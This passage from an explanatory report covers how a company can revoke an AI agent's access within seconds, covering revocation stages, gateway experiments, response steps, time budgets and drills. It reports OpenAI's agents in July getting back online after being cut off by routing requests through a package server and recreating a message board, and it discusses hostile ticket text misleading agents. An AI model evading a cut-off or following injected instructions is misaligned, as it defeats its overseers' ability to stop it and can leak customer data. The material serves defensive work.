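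A company can apply part of the idea without any outside provider's cooperation. It could, for example, keep outgoing email in its own queue and recheck the agent's authority just before sending each message. It could also forbid agents from scheduling jobs directly in the database and run those jobs from a scheduler that makes the same check. Revoking the agent's authority would then stop the queued email and the nightly export, but not work inside a vendor's service.

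### Revoking too much or too little

VERA and root-scoped quiescence are designed to stop an attacker's work without interrupting people who did nothing wrong, by following authority precisely. However, a hostile instruction can spread through messages as well as permissions. If the support agent passed text from ticket 813 to the translation agent, that text may still be in the translation agent's context. VERA would preserve the translation agent because the reporting agent also authorises it, even though it may now be following the attacker's instructions.

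Switching a job to another authority carries a similar risk. The new authority must permit the operation, but that doesn't show that anyone requested it. If the reporting agent's authority also covers customer exports, a planted export could pass the check.

The earlier revocation formula can help here. Suppose that stopping the shared translation agent unnecessarily would cost $2,000 because several teams use it, and that leaving it running during an investigation would cost $20,000 if it has been misled. Stopping it is cheaper if the chance that it has been misled is above about 9%. When the support agent has merely finished a job, that chance is far lower, so the company should withdraw only that one delegation.

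After an attack, it may be best to suspend access broadly and then restore it selectively. The company could pause the translation agent, clear its context and hold all its queued work, then use the delegation graph to decide which teams can use the agent again. This would interrupt some legitimate work, but a delayed translation is easier to fix than a leaked customer list.

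## What does revocation within seconds require, and how is it verified?

A revocation passes through several systems before an agent's calls begin to fail. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu et al.) divides this path into six stages, C0 to C5. In the paper's setting, the authorization server sends a signed message to one or more receivers, and each receiver forwards it to a group of gateways.

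| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The authorization server has recorded the revocation | No other system knows about it |
| C1 | The server has queued a message | The message may not arrive |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message | The receiver may fail to store it |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the message | The gateways may not get it |
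| C4 | Every gateway has stored the refusal and returned a receipt | A call may still take effect |
| C5 | No forbidden effect has occurred during a set period | A gateway missing from the list may still allow calls |

A revocation is complete only when C0 holds and every gateway that could accept the agent's authority has reached C4 and C5. C1 to C3 show only that the message is on its way. Evidence for C5 must come from the system where the effect would occur, such as a file store or database, because a gateway's reply does not prove what happened behind it.

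### Why a stored message proves too little

Evidence up to C3 is not enough to confirm that a revocation worked, because a failed revocation can produce the same evidence. Every gateway might get the message and refuse the agent, or one gateway might never get it and let a call through. Software that checks only this evidence must report the same result in both cases, so if it reports "complete" for the revocation that worked, it will also report "complete" for the one that failed.

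Verifying revocation requires either evidence from the gateways and the effects of calls, or a stronger guarantee about how the system behaves. For example, a gateway could refuse every call when it cannot confirm that its information is current. However, this makes the system less available. Liu and colleagues simulated a status check at every call that refused the call on error. With 20% of the messages suppressed, the check reduced the availability of harmless calls by 20%.

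They tested the argument on 16 machines in Amazon's cloud. Eight were gateways, and the others ran Keycloak (an open-source authorization server), its database, two receivers, a file service, a second database, the software that made the test calls, and a controller that could cause a fault. Each receiver served four gateways. The controller blocked only the path from receiver B to its gateways and left everything else running, so a general outage could not explain the results.

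The experiment had 30 blocks, each with three phases of 225 calls. A call that got through created a real file or database row.

| Phase | Receiver B stored the message | Receipts from B's gateways | Calls that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | Yes | 4 of 4 | 0 of 225 |
| Path blocked | Yes | 0 of 4 | 112 of 225 |
| Path restored | Yes | 4 of 4 | 0 of 225 |

The counts were the same in every block, and again when the researchers repeated the whole experiment on another 16 machines. The 112 calls (49.8%) are the ones the design assigned to receiver B's gateways, so the figure doesn't estimate how often revocation fails in practice. The experiment shows only that an acknowledged revocation can leave half the gateways open.

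A receiver can also poll Keycloak for pending messages instead of waiting for Keycloak to push them. In a separate test, a receiver that polled got the revocation and enforced it. Polling cannot retrieve a message that Keycloak has already pushed successfully, though, because Keycloak no longer lists it as pending. A better design would keep each message pending until the gateways return their receipts.

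### A live agent after revocation

The 225 calls were fixed in advance, whereas a real agent reacts when a tool rejects its call. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an unmodified agent from MCPMark, a benchmark for MCP tools, on ten file and database tasks. They ran each task twice per condition and revoked the agent's authority just after its first call.

| | Normal enforcement | Message stored but not enforced |
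|---|---|---|
| Runs that made later calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Later calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Effects | 0 | 145 |

The agent made about two more calls per run when the gateway refused it, and about 19 when it did not. The small number of refused calls may not hold for other agents, because this one used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and older OpenAI model, and only 4 of the 60 runs in the main comparison passed the benchmark's check. A more capable agent might look for another route after a refusal, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

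Liu and colleagues also built a monitor that collects the evidence and gives one of four verdicts: complete, partly enforced, uncertain or violated. A late receipt cannot clear a violation. They tested the monitor on eight prepared cases, only one of which was truly complete. A rule that stopped at C3 wrongly declared the other seven complete, and a rule that waited for every gateway's receipt got five cases wrong. The monitor made no errors, but the researchers designed the cases for it, so the result confirms its logic, not its performance in a real incident.

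The table shows part of a simulation of 1,000 gateways, in which two of the researchers' expectations failed. One was that combining pushed messages with independent repair would take no more than 8.1 messages per gateway. With independent repair, a gateway that misses a revocation can also get it from its peers or a readable log.

| Messages suppressed | Method | Calls accepted after revocation, per gateway | Messages per gateway |
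|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Push with repair | 0.9 | 8.0 |
| 20% | Reading a log at intervals | 50.5 | 6.0 |
| 50% | Push with repair | 1.7 | 9.5 |
| 50% | Reading a log at intervals | 50.5 | 6.0 |

Push with repair exceeded the researchers' own limit at 50%, so they recorded it as a failure. They did well to keep the limit after seeing the result. A company might still choose push with repair, since three or four extra messages per gateway would prevent about 49 calls.

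They had also expected a schedule that took risk into account to reduce harm by at least 30% on MCPMark's tasks. It missed that target on both measures, and the estimates were slightly worse than for a uniform schedule.

The main experiment was also limited to one cloud region and one kind of fault, and it relied on an experimental Keycloak feature and connecting software that the researchers wrote themselves. The monitor accepts the evidence for C0 to C2 without verifying it. Its verdict applies only to the registered gateways, calls and period, so it does not cover unlisted routes.

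### What the company needs beforehand

These results and the July incidents suggest seven requirements for the software company.

| Requirement | What it means for the support agent |
|---|---|
| One identity per agent | No other agent uses its account or tokens |
| An inventory | A current list of its tools, systems, tokens, scheduled jobs and delegations |
| A refusal point on every path | A gateway in front of all four systems, which accept calls from nowhere else |
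| A block on new tokens | A switch at each authorization server that stops logins and renewals |
| Authority agreed beforehand | A written rule on who or what may cut the agent off |
| A separate administrative route | Accounts and machines for responders that the agent cannot reach |
| A fallback for slow vendors | A way to cut the connection when a vendor cannot revoke quickly |

Identity determines how precisely the company can revoke access. If several agents share a specialist, the revocation order should also name the delegation that has ended, as *VERA* requires.

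An inventory is only useful if it matches what is running. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends a trusted registry of agents that operators regularly compare with the live ones. Systems should refuse any agent or key not in the registry. Even a company that knows its systems well can miss something. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that it had shut down all work involving the models behind the Hugging Face attack, but six days later it found and stopped another, little-used version.

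The company also has to find the ways an agent can send requests without a token. After the first cut-off in July, OpenAI's agents got back online by making the package server send requests for them, according to OpenAI's timeline. An agent also recreated the message board using requests that required no login. Revoking a token cannot stop these requests, so the company needs a network rule that cuts off the machine running the agent, as well as a gateway that checks the agent's credentials.

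**Authority to act** should not depend on who is available. The UK Ministry of Justice's *AWS credentials Remediation Process* tells staff to agree an approach quickly with the affected team if retiring a credential would cause downtime. If the main decision makers are unavailable, security takes precedence over keeping the service running. This rule doesn't help staff determine whether the alarm is real.

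Software may need some of this authority too. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests letting automated oversight systems interrupt agents, since these systems can react faster than people. The revocation service must then check who sent each order. *The Law of Stop* (2026) warns that an agent may obey a stop command without verifying the sender's authority, which would let an outsider shut down the company's agents.

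The same work argues that a stop must rest on **controls the agent cannot alter, disable or get around**. An instruction in the agent's prompt to stop on request does not meet this standard, nor does an administrator account whose password is on a machine the agent can read. For Amazon's cloud, where permission changes need about four seconds to take effect, Agavriloae's *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency* recommends starting with an organisation-level denial that the affected identity cannot edit.

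Finally, some **vendors are slow** to revoke keys, and their customers can do little about it. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, found that deleted keys worked for up to about 23 minutes. He advises treating deletion as a 30-minute operation and monitoring the key's use throughout. If the gateway holds the vendor's key instead of the agent, it can cut off the agent without this wait.

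Someone who has copied the key can bypass the gateway and use the key directly with the vendor. To prepare for this, the company could restrict the key in advance to the gateway's network address, if the vendor allows it, or arrange an emergency way to suspend the whole account. If the vendor offers neither, the safest choice is not to give the agent a key that can export data or spend money there.

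### The order of the response

Once someone has decided to cut off the support agent, the company should take these steps in order.

| Step | Action | Why it comes here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuse the agent at the gateway and pause its process | One rule covers all four systems, and the pause keeps the agent's memory |
| 2 | Block new tokens and renewals | The agent could otherwise replace each token it loses |
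| 3 | Revoke existing tokens and hold delegated and queued work | Copied tokens and scheduled jobs may not go through the gateway |
| 4 | Test that every system refuses the agent | An acknowledgement does not show that access has ended |
| 5 | Copy the evidence | Copying can take longer than all the previous steps together |
| 6 | Tell outside parties | They may still be relying on the agent's authority |
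| 7 | Repair the cause, then replace credentials | New credentials are not safe on a compromised machine |
| 8 | Restore access in stages | A mistake then has limited consequences |

Blocking new tokens before revoking old ones matters most when an attacker can create credentials. AWS re:Post's *Credential Cleanup Procedure* begins by denying the affected user every action that manages credentials. It then cancels live sessions, waits for the change to reach every region, checks the logs for unexpected activity, and only then replaces the credentials. The Ministry of Justice's runbook deletes the keys first and adds a complete block afterwards. That is simpler, but an attacker with the right permissions could make another key before the block is in place.

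Copying the evidence in step 5 is a compromise. AWS would copy it before revoking anything, but a copy that takes 30 seconds cannot come first in a response that has to finish in 10. The pause in step 1 preserves the agent's memory until the copy is made, although connections may time out before then and appear as closed in the copy. If the hosting software cannot pause a process, the company has to choose between preserving the evidence and cutting off the agent faster.

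Responders can also preserve evidence by disabling roles and keys instead of deleting them. AWS's procedure attaches a deny-all rule to the agent's cloud role, so the role remains available for analysis. Leon notes that Google's usage graph puts requests made with any deleted key under a single "unknown" label, so an investigator can't tell whether a thief is still trying the stolen key or an old program is using a different deleted key.

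Files preserved from the outside account that OpenAI's agents had used held the credentials that linked OpenAI's investigation to Hugging Face's. If responders had simply wiped the account, the two companies might have taken longer to make that connection.

Step 6 has a legal side. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that revocation ends an agent's actual authority, but that under common law a company can remain bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith and has not heard about the revocation. Suppose a message offering a refund had already left the support agent's queue when all the agent's tokens were revoked. The customer who accepts the offer an hour later may still have a claim. Notifying customers and partners would limit such claims, but the company can do this in the first ten seconds only if it has prepared the notice and knows whom to contact.

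For step 7, Hugging Face's repairs included closing the code-execution paths that had let the agents in. The company also began replacing credentials beyond those known to be affected. Old credentials should be revoked without waiting for repairs, but putting new ones on a machine an attacker still controls would give the attacker those too.

### Restoring access

To restore the support agent quickly after a false alarm, the company can issue new tokens, remove the gateway's rule and resume the paused process. After an attack, it should start a clean copy of the agent, because the hostile ticket may still be in the paused one's context.

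The agent might begin by reading tickets, then regain access to single customer records, and only later to outside email. After July, OpenAI similarly decided separately for each kind of work whether to turn its models back on, with network limits and extra monitoring. It did not automatically clear even lower-risk cybersecurity tests. *Distributional AGI Safety* also calls for safe ways to resume work when an interruption proves unwarranted.

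Restoring legitimate access after a revocation can fail. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, when an administrator on Amazon's cloud revokes the sessions of an application running on a virtual machine, the service that supplies the machine's credentials does not detect the revocation and provides new ones only when the old ones expire. The legitimate application stays locked out until then. A company that discovers this during an incident may be tempted to lift the block, which would also let the attacker back in.

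AWS re:Post advises keeping the block on old sessions for 36 hours, because removing it earlier could make a session that the attacker still holds usable again. Meanwhile, a restored agent can work in a new session.

### A budget of ten seconds

Suppose the company allows 10 seconds from the revocation order to confirmation that the support agent has lost access. The 10 seconds start after detection and the decision to revoke. The times below are illustrative.

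| Action | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Check who gave the order and record it | 0.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Refuse the agent at the gateway and pause it | 0.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Block new tokens at the authorization servers | 0.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Revoke existing tokens and hold queued work | 2.5 s | 6.5 s |
| Make test calls to every system | 6.5 s | 9.0 s |
| Reserve | 9.0 s | 10.0 s |

At 5 calls a second, an agent that always goes through the gateway could make at most 7 calls after the revocation order. A thief who uses a copied token to call the systems directly could make 32 calls before the systems refuse it, or about 540 at the pace Kolhe claims for agents. Most of the benefit of revoking an ordinary misled agent's token therefore comes in the first second and a half. The rest of the time budget is mainly for stopping copied tokens and verifying the revocation.

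The company could also start revoking existing tokens at 0.5 seconds and repeat the step at 2.5 seconds to catch any token issued in between. This would usually shorten a thief's access by two seconds, but the company would have to send every order twice.

The software has to contact the four systems in parallel. If each takes 4 seconds, contacting them one after another would make that step alone take 16 seconds. A person can order the revocation, but software has to carry it out because an employee wouldn't have time to log in to four consoles.

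A single slow system can make the whole revocation miss its time limit. If the email service needs five minutes, as Exchange did in some of ERNW's tests, speeding up the other steps won't help. The company could make the email service accept messages only from the gateway, so that the refusal at 1.5 seconds also covers email. Otherwise, it should report a revocation delay of five minutes for this agent, even if the other three systems are faster.

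Collecting proof also takes time. When Liu and colleagues tested their monitor, recording the receipts took 3.5 milliseconds for eight gateways but 3.8 seconds for 1,024, which is longer than the 2.5 seconds set aside for testing here. They suggest that a production version would need to write receipts in batches or use a different database.

### A drill with harmless calls

The company has to do a test revocation to find out whether it meets the time budget. The AWS Security Blog describes the basic test for temporary cloud credentials: obtain a credential, apply the rule that should block it, and check that the cloud refuses a request made with it. A drill for the support agent needs a few more parts.

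1. Create a test agent with its own identity and the same kinds of tokens and connections as the support agent. Give it access only to dummy records and a mailbox that the company owns.
2. Make one call to each system to confirm that access works. A refusal later on means little if the call would have failed anyway.
3. Start sending 5 harmless calls a second to each system, such as reading a dummy record or emailing the test mailbox.
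4. Give the order through the same tool that responders would use, and record the time.
5. Keep calling until every system has refused all calls for several minutes.
6. Look in the databases and the mailbox for effects that arrived after the order.
7. Restore the test agent and record how long that takes.

In some drills, the gateway should let the revoked test agent's calls through. Otherwise it blocks every call, and the drill can't show whether the database would accept a stolen token. The test tokens should also be far from expiry, because a token that expires during the drill looks as if someone revoked it. A second test agent, whose access should survive, can show whether the revocation order cuts off too much. The company can also queue a harmless email before the order and check that it never arrives.

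Leon's measurements show why the calls have to continue after the first refusal. In each of ten trials, he deleted a Google key and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The keys stopped working after about 8 minutes in the fastest trial, 16 in the median and 23 in the slowest. Before then, some requests succeeded and others failed. One minute after deletion, Google accepted 79% of requests in one trial and 5% in another.

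If a system still accepts a random 5% of calls made with a revoked token, the 12 test calls that fit into 2.5 seconds will all fail 54% of the time, and the company would wrongly believe that the token no longer works. A 95% chance of having at least one call accepted takes 59 calls, or about 24 a second over the 2.5 seconds budgeted for testing. A result after 10 seconds is therefore provisional for any system that runs on many servers, and the test calls should continue in the background.

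Results also varied by location. When Leon sent requests from three regions at once, the median success rate over the whole period was 22% from Southeast Asia and about 49% from both the eastern United States and western Europe. A drill run only from the company's office could therefore miss the slowest servers. Revocation times also varied widely by credential type. Google's service account keys stopped working after about 5 seconds, and its newer Gemini keys after about a minute. Google at first declined to change the behaviour of the older keys, but reopened Leon's report in May 2026 as a top-priority bug.

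For each system, the delay runs from the revocation order to the last call the system accepted. The company should measure all the times by one clock. If it relied on the email service's own log, a clock six seconds slow would make the delay look six seconds shorter, and one six seconds fast would add an error equal to most of the time limit. These results from 20 drills are invented.

| System | Median delay | Longest delay |
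|---|---|---|
| Ticket system | 1.4 s | 2.1 s |
| Customer database | 2.2 s | 3.8 s |
| Document store | 3.0 s | 6.0 s |
| Email service | 4.6 s | 190 s |

Every median is under 5 seconds, but in one drill the email service kept accepting calls for more than three minutes after revocation, enough time for 950 calls. An agent that has already read customer records needs only the email service to leak them. The company should therefore record the slowest system's delay in each drill and report the median and maximum of those delays.

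The longest revocation time seen in a few drills can be too optimistic. If 20 drills in a row finish within 10 seconds, the true share of late revocations could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper bound to below 5% takes 59 drills in a row without a late revocation. AWS recommends testing containment every quarter, and at that rate 59 drills would take almost 15 years. Quarterly exercises suit the people who need to practise decisions and restoration, but software can run the test-agent drill every night and reach 59 in two months.

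The company should also test how the revocation tool handles a failure. It could block the path to one gateway, as Liu and colleagues did, and check that the tool reports an incomplete result instead of success. A drill tests only the connections on its list, so someone should regularly compare that list with the network's record of where the agent's machines have sent traffic.
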